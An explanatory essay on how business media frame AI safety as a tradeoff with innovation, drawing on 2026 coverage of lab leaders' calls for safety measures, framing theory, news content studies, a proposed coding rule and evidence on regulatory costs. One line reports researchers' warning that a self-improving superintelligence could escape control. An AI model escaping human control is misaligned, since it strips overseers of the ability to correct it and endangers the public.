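# How business media framing of AI risk as a tradeoff shapes executive and policy decisions

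## What does it mean to frame AI safety as a tradeoff?

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations prominent and suggests what the issue is about. News about artificial intelligence often frames AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, as a tradeoff with innovation, speed or competitiveness, in which more of one means less of the other. This matters because the readers of business news include executives, who decide how fast to deploy AI and how thoroughly to test it, and the politicians and officials who write the rules for it. If the frame skews their sense of the risk, their decisions also affect people who never read the coverage.

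### Two articles from September 2026

In September 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies asked for a slowdown in their own industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a plan to give outside evaluators offices, access badges and laptops inside AI companies, and to have governments help rival companies coordinate. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called for mandatory national safety requirements. Huamani (2026) reported these proposals for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* and noted that both companies had already committed to letting the evaluators in.

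On September 16, the business channel Fox Business covered the same calls in *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026). The first half of the headline describes the calls, and the second half cites critics who warn that "regulation could stifle innovation". The companies want safety measures, while the critics object to regulation, which overlaps with safety measures but isn't the same thing. OpenAI's national requirements would be regulation, but a company can give an evaluator a badge and a laptop without any new law. A reader who takes the second half of the headline as an answer to the first may conclude that safety measures themselves threaten innovation, which is a broader claim than the one the headline attributes to the critics.

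Revell's summary line is looser, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft addressing the safety of their most advanced models "amid concerns about innovation, competition and China". The word "amid" doesn't specify how safety and these concerns affect each other, or whose concerns they are. The preview line for social media mentions no competing concerns, only that companies are raising alarms and researchers warn that a self-improving superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could escape control.

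Six days later, the news site Axios ran a longer article on the subject in its business section. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) is still short, but it contrasts safety with several different things.

| Part of the article | On the safety side | Set against it |
|---|---|---|
| Title for sharing | AI safety | "Market domination", with $7 trillion at stake |
| Web address | AI safety | AI speed |
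| Opening sentence | The push for AI safety | The race for supremacy between labs, companies and countries |
| "Why it matters" | Independent oversight and a slowdown | Trillions of dollars in incentives to keep advancing |
| "Follow the money" | Slowing down | Speed, because it pays better |
| "Between the lines" | Safety | "Rapid-fire model improvement" |
| "Reality check" | A safe future for AI | Nothing: the people quoted expect progress and safety together |

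Domination, speed, money and better models are different things, and a company could give up one and keep the others. Much of the article also concerns incentives, a narrower matter than whether safety and progress are compatible. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing stock-market listings at valuations in the trillions, and that Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over five years, on which the labs will have to earn a profit. All of that could be true even if safe development were technically easy. The doubt that anyone can scale AI safely comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who left over safety concerns. He accepts the tradeoff and chooses safety, so opponents of regulation are not the only people who use this frame. Near the end, Mills includes the opposing view of an executive at the software company Palantir, who thinks people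 can work out how to scale the models safely.

Other journalists used different contrasts to report much the same news. The day before Revell's article, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) contrasted the executives' requests with a president and a Congress in no hurry to act. Two weeks later, PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) contrasted the companies' warnings with their interest in setting the terms of their own oversight. The two business outlets didn't always use the tradeoff either. On Fox Business, Compton and Lachter's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026) led with the threat and did not weigh it against innovation. At Axios, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) carried the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" These later stories responded partly to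 new events, so they don't allow a clean comparison of wordings, but they do show that the tradeoff was a choice. Only a count of many articles can establish how often the business press makes that choice.

### The terms

The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a standard definition of framing in *Framing* (1993). To frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text need not do all four. The critics in Revell's headline define the problem as lost innovation and name regulation as the cause. They leave the remedy, to regulate less, implied. Entman also stressed that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes.

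Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing. Equivalence framing describes the same facts in different words. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives the example of an economic programme described as producing either "95% employment" or "5% unemployment". Emphasis framing stresses some true considerations about an issue over others, as when one speaker treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a question of free speech and another as a question of public safety.

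The tradeoff frame is an emphasis frame. "Companies want safety measures" and "regulation could stifle innovation" are separate claims, and each could be true or false regardless of the other. Experiments on equivalent wordings therefore have limited relevance. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, reports a review in which about nine in ten frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames, so there is plenty of more relevant evidence. Brugman also reports the main criticism of this evidence, which is that when two messages stress different considerations, researchers cannot easily distinguish an effect of framing from the effect of simply bringing a topic to mind. The usual reply is that politicians and journalists talk this way, so experiments that exclude emphasis frames miss most framing in practice.

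False balance means giving two positions similar coverage when the evidence or expert opinion strongly favours one. A familiar example is a television debate between one climate scientist and one person who denies that humans are warming the planet. Quoting two sides is a problem only when one has far less support than the other.

Business media are the financial newspapers, business sections and channels, trade press and management magazines that managers read. Examples include Fox Business and the business section of Axios.

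### Balance, race and cost

Tradeoff frames come in at least three forms, and these make different assumptions about the world.

In the balance form, safety and innovation are two goods, and the task is to find the right mix. In *The outlook for AI safety regulation in the US*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Andrews called the balance between "protecting AI safety versus promoting innovation" a common theme in debates over laws in the European Union, California, South Korea and Brazil. Andrews added that people in the field think such debates sometimes miss the complexity of AI. The balance form assumes that the two goods compete, even though it sounds moderate, and it makes a middle position look reasonable before anyone has asked how large the risk is.

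In the race form of the tradeoff, caution at home lets a rival win, usually China or a competing company, so the downside of safety depends on what the rival does. President Trump's "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", which Mills quotes, is a pure example. Another is Vice President JD Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the future, which *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), an article on AI policy, cites as typical.

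The cost form of this framing presents safety as an expense. When the US government moved in 2023 to make AI companies report to it, the investor Martin Casado objected in the Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, that this would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. Even if such a claim is correct, the expense may be worthwhile. To judge that, a reader needs to know how large the expense is and what benefits it brings, including the accidents it prevents.

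These forms are often combined. Companies invoke both cost and competition when they warn that compliance costs will drive development to countries with lighter rules. Such wording was already in use in September 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported arguments that AI regulation should be "balanced" to avoid suppressing innovation. Five days later, another Fortune article (2023) described many industry leaders as saying that regulation would stifle innovation and threaten America's position with China. Some executives from the same industry had just raised their hands in favour of regulation at a Senate meeting.

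*The Digital Gorilla* goes further, arguing that mainstream narratives largely treat AI policy as a zero-sum game in which each gain for safety is a loss for innovation. It supports this with quotations, which can illustrate the pattern but not show how common it is. The quotation from the safety side also fits the claim poorly. In it, Merve Hickok, the president of a digital policy group, warns that a European proposal would let unsafe AI systems loose, but she makes no claim about innovation.

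### When the frame is accurate

Framing AI safety as a tradeoff doesn't distort anything if the frame correctly describes a real tradeoff. Suppose a company with a hundred engineers moves ten of them from building features to testing for dangerous behaviour. It will ship fewer features this quarter, and a journalist can accurately report that. But if the tests catch a fault that would have occupied thirty engineers after release, by the next quarter the company may have both a safer product and more features than it would have had without the tests. Whether a decision is a tradeoff can therefore depend on whether it is judged over three months or six.

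Economists picture a tradeoff as a frontier, a curve that joins the best available combinations of two goods. A company on the curve can get more safety only by giving up some innovation. A company below it, because of waste or poor tools, can have more of both, and a new method can push the whole curve outward. *Position* (2025), a policy proposal, relies on such a shift. It would require companies to release a small open model alongside each leading one, so that outside researchers could develop safety methods on the small model and transfer them to the large one. *Position* concludes that the dilemma between safety and innovation is false. That conclusion is too strong, because the paper only predicts that its rule would push the curve outward, and other tradeoffs would remain even if the rule succeeded. Determining whether making AI safer slows innovation in practice requires evidence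 about particular measures.

The race form can also be accurate when it describes a lab acting alone. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race, but each would lose customers and investors by slowing alone. Caution would let the rival win if only one lab slowed down, but an agreement to slow together would leave neither behind. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a similar situation. The leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but they compete with one another, two of them have had stock-market plans, and the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. The labs' proposals therefore depend on cooperation and, to an extent, on government. An article can accurately report the pressure on a single company, but if it presents that pressure as a reason why nobody can ever slow down, it also claims that agreement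 is impossible, which needs separate support.

Huamani and Chan also quote Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who described success without weighing one goal against another. He suggested judging AI as people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and do not crash. The tradeoff remains, since airlines delay flights for repairs, but the comparison treats punctuality and safety as parts of a single standard of good performance.

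### Three tests of distortion

Framing distorts judgement when the presentation changes it in a way that the information given does not justify. Three questions help to distinguish distortion from influence.

One test of a frame is whether it changes a reader's judgement when the facts stay the same. The underlying standard, which Druckman calls preference invariance, is that a preference should not depend on arbitrary features of how someone describes a choice. People violated it in the classic experiment, switching between disease programmes when researchers described the same outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved. The test is harder to apply to emphasis frames, because the reader of a different article has usually learned something different. A manager who becomes warier of AI rules after learning that critics expect them to slow innovation may be responding sensibly to new information.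 Druckman's review concluded that citizens generally use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, despite some isolated failures. Brugman notes that even equivalent wordings can carry information, since a speaker's choice of words hints at what the speaker thinks. A fair test of the tradeoff frame would therefore give every reader the same facts about AI and vary only the headline or the order of the facts.

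*Does the reader come to believe that fewer options exist than really do?* Entman's example is American news before the 1991 Gulf War. Journalists reported a real argument between two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, but the argument did not include negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Because few people heard of negotiation, few supported it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that misframing closes off solutions in AI policy in the same way. A choice between slowing down and winning leaves out restraint by everyone at once, which the labs were requesting, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Survey designers can also narrow the options with a forced choice, a question that makes people pick one of two goals and doesn't offer "both". Yet safety and innovation are not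 opposites by definition. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), a content analysis (a systematic coding of many texts), allowed a story to count as cautious, pro-innovation, both or neither. An omission narrows the reader's choices only if the omitted option is a real one. Amodei himself concedes that cooperation with China would be difficult, and a journalist who leaves out a global agreement may have judged it unachievable.

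False balance can lead readers to misjudge what experts think. Researchers can measure this by asking readers how many experts hold a view and comparing the answers with surveys of the experts, but both groups must be asked about the same precise claim. Revell's headline pairs companies with critics, who are not on opposite sides of one proposition. An economist, for example, could think that advanced AI is dangerous and also that a particular law would slow research. A reader can't tell from the headline who the critics are or how many there are, so it doesn't support the inference that specialists are evenly split over whether AI is dangerous, whatever the true division is.

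### From a quotation to a rule

A frame in the business press can distort policy only if several things happen in sequence. A source offers the frame to a journalist, the journalist uses it in an article, and the article changes a reader's view of the risk. The reader then makes a different decision, and that decision makes it into a company policy or a law. Any one of these steps can fail even if the others don't, so each needs its own evidence.

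An article's wording can come from its sources or from the journalist. Entman thought that journalists who follow the rules of objectivity can still let the most skilful sources impose a frame, because a few contrary facts scattered through a story do not challenge that frame. The Palantir executive's remark near the end of Mills's article may be one such fact. But phrases such as "stifle innovation" have been in use for years, so a journalist can use one without any source having pushed it.

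Entman warned that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence its audience. Druckman separates frames in communication, the words a speaker uses, from frames in thought, a person's own understanding of a situation. A content analysis can detect only the former. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes research in which media coverage influenced public opinion, especially about new technologies that ordinary citizens have little experience of. An executive who has run AI projects for years has that experience and may be harder to sway, so findings about the general public do not necessarily apply to decision makers (executives and board members, elected politicians, and the officials who write or apply rules).

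Media framing affects the later steps, where executives and legislators make decisions, even less directly. An executive who sees safety as a cost still has to agree on a budget with colleagues and lawyers. A legislator hears from lobbyists, voters and party leaders as well as the press, and most bills either change before they pass or never pass.

Decision makers can also influence coverage. Trump is a source in Mills's article and one of the people whose decisions such articles might affect, and the executives in Revell's headline run companies that will have to follow any new rules. When coverage and policy share the same vocabulary, the policy makers may have supplied it. To show that the articles influenced decisions, researchers have to assign them to readers at random, or at least establish that the coverage changed before the decision makers did.

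## How does the press that managers read cover AI?

Trade and business outlets cover AI more favourably than general newspapers do, and AI news overall gives company representatives a lot of space. It is much less certain how often business media present safety and innovation as a tradeoff, because researchers have mostly coded the tone, topics and sources of AI news, which don't show whether an article makes that claim.

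### Tone in trade and business media

The most direct evidence on news about AI in companies comes from Denmark. For *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) collected 1,189 articles published in 2025, mostly from print editions, and kept the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. All three are trained journalists, and they rated 47% of these articles positive about AI, 32% neutral and 21% negative. They also gave each article one main topic. The most common was strategy and positioning (33%), which covers a company's plans, investments and place in the market, followed by technology and development (19%).

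Trade media, such as the engineering newspaper Ingeniøren, were much less critical than national news media. Vestergaard and colleagues rated 54% of trade articles positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% positive and 34% negative in the national media. Regulation, responsibility and data security were the main topic of 18% of national articles but 6% of trade articles. A Danish manager who relies on the trade press will therefore seldom see an article mainly about the rules for AI, let alone one that weighs them against innovation. If trade journalists elsewhere make similar choices, their readers may misjudge the risks of AI mostly because they rarely read about those risks.

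These ratings of tone cover only headlines and subheadings, so an article with a cheerful headline could count as positive even if its second half described a failed project. The coders also had trouble agreeing on tone. In a first trial on ten articles, using a five-point scale, all three chose the same rating for only 25% of the articles. Agreement improved in a second trial with a three-point scale, but they reused the same ten articles and give no agreement figure for the full set. The national group also includes Børsen, a business daily, so the comparison doesn't fully separate business media from other media. If Børsen is as favourable as the trade press, the other national newspapers must be more critical than the national group as a whole.

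Some of the coverage that Vestergaard and colleagues rated negative urges managers to move faster, rather than warning them about AI. One of their examples of a negative headline is "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", which warns managers about using too little automation. They also rated 78% of the articles about companies with little or no AI as negative, and they note that the coverage largely portrayed such companies as lagging behind, slow or threatened. The codebook is also limited as a tool for studying tradeoffs, because it lists innovation among the reasons to rate an article positive and risk among the reasons to rate it negative. This design puts the two at opposite ends of one scale, however an article relates them. A story about a company that won customers by making its AI safer would have no category of its own.

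Studies in two other countries fit the Danish pattern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press* (Vergeer, 2020) examined AI articles from all newspapers in the Netherlands between 2000 and 2018. Business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones, according to the summary of Vergeer's results in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). In Brazil, *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that financial news made up most of the business media's coverage of AI. One cluster of articles followed the share prices of companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia and often credited AI for the companies' success, and journalists writing about a day's trading have little occasion to discuss safety.

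The Wall Street Journal is the only leading financial newspaper whose tone these studies report separately. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the Journal, The New York Times and The Washington Post between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained coders recorded whether the benefits or the drawbacks of AI dominated each article. Their agreement was high, generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

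| Outlets and period | Mainly favourable | Neither | Mainly unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish trade media, 2025 | 54% | 35% | 11% |
| Danish national media, 2025 | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| The Wall Street Journal, 2021–22 | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| The New York Times, 2021–22 | 38% | 18% | 43% |
| The Washington Post, 2021–22 | 29% | 21% | 50% |

The Danish rows are based on ratings of headlines and subheadings, and the American rows on ratings of articles, so only comparisons within a country are sound. In the United States, the Journal published about two articles dominated by benefits for every one dominated by costs, while The Washington Post did nearly the reverse.

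The Journal's politics, rather than its business readership, may explain its coverage. Vicsek and colleagues describe the newspaper as further to the right than the other two, and cite research that found left-leaning outlets more critical of AI. Their sample includes only one business newspaper, so they can't separate the effect of its politics from that of its readership. The Danish results make it less likely that politics is the whole explanation, since trade magazines about engineering or cars are not obviously partisan.

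Although the Journal's coverage was favourable, Vicsek and colleagues found that its articles were no more likely to contain grand promises than those in the other newspapers, and some were about the gap between hype and reality. Most of the costs they counted were not the serious harms that AI safety is concerned with. Over half of all the articles mentioned that AI worked poorly or had limits, and about a quarter raised power, regulation or oversight. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared. The sample ends five months before the release of ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it how the Journal covers the risks that AI executives were warning of in 2026.

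### How cautious is North American news?

In a review of 30 studies, most of the research found that news coverage evaluated AI largely positively and framed it in economic terms. Nielsen cites the review in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* to dispute a complaint from many people in the technology industry that the press is relentlessly negative about AI. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a newer analysis of The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo between 2020 and 2023, which found the reporting more nuanced and critical than previously assumed.

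*The Many Morals of AI* is the largest recent comparison, with 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 are about AI. The other 4,000, included for comparison, matched a search for AI but had a different main subject. The articles date from January 2022 to September 2024, so the study doesn't cover the two years since. It is also not a study of business media, although the Journal supplied 1,112 of the 2,832 North American articles about AI, more than any other newspaper in the region.

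Two language models read each article, wrote its moral in one sentence and reduced it to one to three keywords. An article counted as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list that included "risk", "safety" and "accountability". A second list, for innovation, included "growth", "efficiency" and "opportunity". North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than articles from the other regions. When the researchers adjusted for whether an article was positive, neutral or negative, the gap fell to 5.0 points. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn, so no single newspaper accounted for it.

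The researchers attribute much of the original gap to the generally negative tone of North American news. In their model, 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8% of those in the comparison set. By this measure, the same four newspapers' coverage of AI was somewhat less negative than their coverage of other subjects. In the other regions, the share of negative articles was far lower, at 13% to 15% for AI and 15% to 25% for the comparison set.

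There are two reasons to be careful with this explanation. First, a warning that AI could cause a disaster makes an article both cautionary and negative, so adjusting for negativity removes some of the caution that the researchers wanted to measure. The 5.0 points may therefore understate how much North American journalists worry about AI in particular. Second, the comparison figure of 40.8% is doubtful because it may not measure how gloomy the newspapers' other reporting was. The instructions printed in the appendix ask the models how an article represents AI, and the paper gives no different wording for articles about other subjects. An election story with one line about faked videos might have counted as negative because of that line.

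Where the caution appears may matter more for managers. In the North American articles, stories involving finance, semiconductors, retail and healthcare were generally more positive about AI, while those involving politics, law, media and entertainment were more negative. Vestergaard and colleagues noticed a similar division in Denmark, where criticism often appeared outside the stories that presented AI as innovation and growth. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019), an older study, allows a rough check. It coded 399 articles published between 2009 and 2018 in five newspapers, not including the Journal. Of the 143 articles mainly about business and the economy, 51 discussed only benefits, 15 only risks, 31 both and 46 neither.

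Readers who find AI's benefits on the business pages and its dangers on the politics pages have to work out how the two are related. Some may conclude that safety conflicts with business success, even though no article makes that claim. This is a guess about readers, but it means that counting explicit tradeoff claims could miss part of what the coverage conveys.

### Who supplies the frame?

Companies have been prominent in AI news since before the current boom. In *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). According to the same press release, a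 third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. Nielsen describes that figure as a third of the individual sources, not of the articles, which is probably right, since the study's summary describes industry as the largest group of sources.

Chuan and colleagues found people from business in 64.7% of their American articles and scientists in 29.1%. The business figure is about twice the British figure for industry, but the two aren't directly comparable because the American figure is a share of articles and the British one is a share of people quoted. Since an article can quote several people, industry could provide a third of everyone quoted and still appear in two-thirds of the articles.

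Vicsek and colleagues show the link between sources and tone most clearly. They recorded whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, either a commercial one or that of a university researcher describing a system from their own laboratory. Benefits dominated 71% of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 46% of those that also quoted others, and 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake.

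Such a steep decline fits the idea that vendors supply a favourable frame and other sources dilute it. But an article's subject can also determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter covering a product launch will probably quote the company and describe what the product does, while one investigating a wrongful arrest will talk to lawyers. Adding a critic to the launch story might change its tone much less than the percentages suggest.

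Journalists can also challenge optimistic claims without quoting a critic. In a fifth of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, costs still dominated because the journalists gave their own negative opinions. This happened in 38% of such articles in The New York Times and 7% in the Journal. These percentages are based on small numbers, with only 52 articles divided among three newspapers, but they suggest that optimistic executives are challenged less often in the business newspaper.

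Journalists supply much of the interpretation in AI news. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) covers 1,588 articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, including the Journal. Coders identified interpretations of AI, or frames, and recorded who voiced each one. Journalists accounted for 62.6% of the frames, business people for 13.4%, scientists for 11.5% and politicians for 3.2%. Business people supplied a little over a third of the frames that did not come from journalists, which is close to the British figure from 2018.

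The most common frame was progress, at 35.5%, and most uses of it were favourable. Ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames the researchers had defined in advance. These results don't show whether companies or journalists originated the favourable frames, because a journalist who paraphrases a company's announcement would presumably count as the speaker. To find out, researchers would have to compare articles with the press releases and interviews behind them.

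Vicsek and colleagues rated whole articles and found that costs dominated 63% of the 35 that quoted politicians or government officials. Zai and colleagues rated speakers and found that politicians in the newspapers they studied mostly described AI as progress with economic benefits. Both findings can be true, because a minister may praise AI in an article that is mostly about its faults. Finding out whether politicians supply the tradeoff frame requires the second method, which separates the speaker's claims from the rest of the article.

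### The language of a race

The race form of the tradeoff frame, in which caution lets a rival win, depends on readers already seeing AI as a race. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology measured how common that picture was. They searched more than seven million English-language articles published by American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then searched these for words associated with four frames: competition, an economic gold rush, a world without work, and killer robots.

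Competition was the most common of the four frames, with 1,702 occurrences, but it was still rare. In 2020, it appeared in 1.3% of the articles that mentioned AI, and more than 95% of all the articles contained none of the four frames. Many of those were plain financial reports. The search also counted a word such as "rivalry" or "battle" only if it appeared within about 20 characters of a mention of AI. An article could describe a race at length without meeting that condition, so the true share is probably higher.

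PR Newswire, a service that distributes press releases, used the competition frame most often, with 380 occurrences, and the business magazine Forbes came second with 230. The investment sites Morningstar and TheStreet.com had 111 and 109, slightly more than The New York Times with 105. PR Newswire and two other press-release services, PRWeb and Business Wire, together accounted for 509 occurrences, or about 30% of the total. Companies were therefore publishing a good deal of race language themselves. These are raw counts, however, and a service that publishes huge numbers of releases can top the list even if few of them mention a race. The counts also don't show whether journalists copied the language.

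News coverage of AI emphasizes competition more in some countries than in others. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) compared 836 English-language articles on AI and big data with 826 in Spanish, covering roughly 2019 to 2024. The English sources included the Journal and The Australian Financial Review alongside general newspapers. Corporate investment, market competition and the rivalry between the United States and China were prominent topics in the English articles but had no equivalent in the Spanish ones, which gave more attention to European regulation. Geography explains some of this difference, because the largest technology companies are American and one of the Spanish-language countries in the sample is in the European Union.

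An article can frame AI as a competition without framing its risks as a tradeoff. Imbrie and colleagues defined the competition frame as a race between two or more actors, which could be companies or governments. An article about two software companies fighting for customers would count, even if both tested their products thoroughly. To present the race form of the tradeoff, an article must also claim that testing, oversight or regulation would help the rival, and their search did not look for that claim.

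### Counting tradeoff claims

The other studies also do not show how articles connected risks and benefits. Chuan and colleagues found both in 24.8% of their articles. About half of the articles in Vicsek and colleagues' sample emphasised one side but also mentioned the other. A journalist may report that an AI system detects tumours quickly and that it has leaked patients' data, without suggesting that better security would make it slower. Another may report that hospitals buy the system because it is secure, in which case safety and commercial success rise together.

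A content analysis could measure the tradeoff frame directly with a rule applied sentence by sentence, treating a headline and its subheading as one sentence. A coder would record a tradeoff claim only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The sentence mentions a way of making AI safer, such as testing, outside oversight, a pause in development or a law against harmful uses.
2. It mentions innovation, speed or competitiveness.
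3. It states or clearly implies that more safety reduces the other goal or makes it more expensive, or that pursuing the other goal reduces safety.

For each claim, the coder would then note whether the journalist or a quoted person makes it, whether it concerns a particular measure or safety in general, and whether it takes the balance, race or cost form. Claims that safety *helps* innovation need their own code. Without one, researchers couldn't tell a newspaper that reports only tradeoffs from one that reports both possibilities.

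An article about a bank might say, "The assistant answers customers in seconds, but last month it leaked their account details." Chuan and colleagues would have counted both the benefit and the risk. But the sentence doesn't meet the rule, because it doesn't mention a way to make the assistant safer or suggest that a safer one would be slower.

If the journalist had written, "The bank tested its assistant for three more months, and a rival launched first," the sentence would imply that the bank lost its lead because of a safety measure. A coder would record this as a tradeoff claim in the race form, made in the journalist's own voice about a particular measure. A study of tone would miss the claim because the tone is neutral. Coders count such claims whether or not they are accurate.

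Real headlines will be harder to code. Revell's Fox Business headline, which warns that "regulation could stifle innovation", meets the conditions if the coder reads the regulation as a way of making AI safer. The coder would then record it as a claim by critics about regulation. Coders would probably disagree about vaguer lines, such as the "amid concerns" summary of the same article. Researchers could give such lines a separate code and report the results with and without them. They should also have at least two people code the same articles independently, since the Danish trial showed that coders may agree little even about something as familiar as tone.

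Software could speed up the work, but poorly chosen software can change the results. Zai and colleagues analysed their newspapers a second time with automated methods. Politicians' share of the voices rose from 3.2% to 32.8%, and journalists' share fell from 62.6% to 14.6%, largely because the software counted people who were the grammatical subject of a sentence, whether or not they were expressing a view. The software also classified most uses of the progress frame as unfavourable, whereas human coders had classified most as favourable. Recent language models follow context much better than those methods, but researchers would still have to check the models' classifications against human coding, especially for the third condition, which depends on what a sentence implies.

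The choice of articles matters as much as the rule. None of these content analyses gives separate results for the Financial Times, Bloomberg, The Economist or Harvard Business Review, although many executives read them. Paywalls are part of the reason financial publications are missing. Vestergaard and colleagues had to drop 14 articles from the financial weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev because they could not get past its paywall. Allaham and colleagues could download only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had selected, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls and sign-up pages. A study of business media would need subscriptions or a licensed archive.

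A study would also need to count articles with tradeoff claims as a share of those that discuss AI safety or regulation. If researchers used all articles that mention AI, earnings reports and product news would make the frame look negligible. With 400 business media articles on safety or regulation, an estimate that 30% contain a tradeoff claim would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. The researchers could then apply the same rule to general newspapers from the same weeks, so that both groups of journalists were reporting on the same events.

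## Does making AI safer really slow innovation?

Whether a reported tradeoff between AI safety and innovation is real depends on the safety measure. Some measures delay a product by weeks or months, while others take almost no time or money. For several measures that governments are considering, nobody seems to have measured how much time or money they would take. Much of the best evidence comes from privacy and labour law, and applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

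### Three ways to release a product

Suppose a company has built an AI assistant that pays its customers' bills, and the managers have to choose a release plan. A serious incident would be the assistant sending large sums to the wrong people. The numbers in this example are imaginary.

| Plan | Time to release | Chance of a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| A: the usual tests | 4 weeks | 5% |
| B: longer testing by hand | 10 weeks | 2% |
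| C: better automated tests | 4 weeks | 3% |

Plan C is as quick as Plan A and less risky, so a manager who cares about speed and safety has no reason to choose A. Choosing between B and C does involve a tradeoff, because B removes one more percentage point of risk but takes six more weeks.

Suppose a journalist writes about the company and lists only A and B. The article is accurate, including its statement that the safer plan takes longer, but readers never learn about C. An impatient manager may then pick A and accept a 5% risk, when C would have been just as fast with a 3% risk. A cautious manager may overestimate the benefit of B, because its six-week delay lowers the risk by three percentage points compared with A but only one compared with C.

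How much this matters depends on what delay costs. If an incident would cost the company $100 million, each percentage point of risk costs it $1 million on average. B is then better than A if delay costs less than $500,000 a week, but better than C only if delay costs less than about $167,000 a week. A company that loses $300,000 for each week of delay would choose B from the short list and C from the full one, so relying on the article would make it too slow. A company that loses $1 million a week would choose A from the short list instead of C, so relying on the article would make it too reckless. At $100,000 a week, the company would choose B from either list, and the omission would do no harm.

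The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. If an incident would cost customers and banks another $900 million, each percentage point of risk costs everyone a combined $10 million, and B is better than C unless delay costs more than about $1.67 million a week. The company losing $300,000 a week would still prefer C if it counted only its own losses, but its customers would want it to wait, and better reporting wouldn't remove that conflict.

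Plan C also took engineers away from other work to write the automated tests. The company can reuse those tests for its next product, though, so the average time spent on them per release falls with each new product.

### The argument that the choice is false

Europe regulates technology companies more strictly than the United States and has few large ones, which people who believe in the tradeoff often cite as evidence. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts these figures but attributes the gap mainly to Europe's fragmented market, more limited access to capital, harsher bankruptcy laws and lower recruitment of foreign talent, rather than to technology regulation.

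Bradford's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats the gap as proof that regulation kills innovation. But it doesn't show that the rules contributed nothing to the gap, and she accepts that compliance weighs more heavily on small companies. Her evidence supports a more modest conclusion than her title, namely that a country can have strict rules and a strong technology industry if it gets other things right. That evidence also covers whole economies over decades, so a manager can't use it to predict whether one more round of testing will delay a product.

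Bradford also draws on the economist Michael Porter, who argued that a well-designed rule can push companies to invent better products or processes, and that the gains can exceed the cost of complying. One of her examples is Apple's 2021 change to the iPhone, which began asking users whether apps could track them. Meta's share price fell by 26% in February 2022 after the company disclosed that the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, while Apple's own advertising revenue rose sharply. Apple profited from protecting its users, but Bradford describes the change as a business strategy and not only a response to regulation, and Apple kept access to the data generated on its own devices. Since protection can be profitable for one company and expensive for another, an article about its effect on "innovation" has to specify which companies it means.

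In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the knowledge and staff to regulate it well later. Companies would report safety information to a government office and publish their safety policies, and the law would protect employees who reveal serious dangers. Winter and Bullock expect these measures to have almost no effect on innovation. For example, they estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They concede that outside audits would be somewhat more burdensome, and that forcing companies to publish trade secrets would harm innovation.

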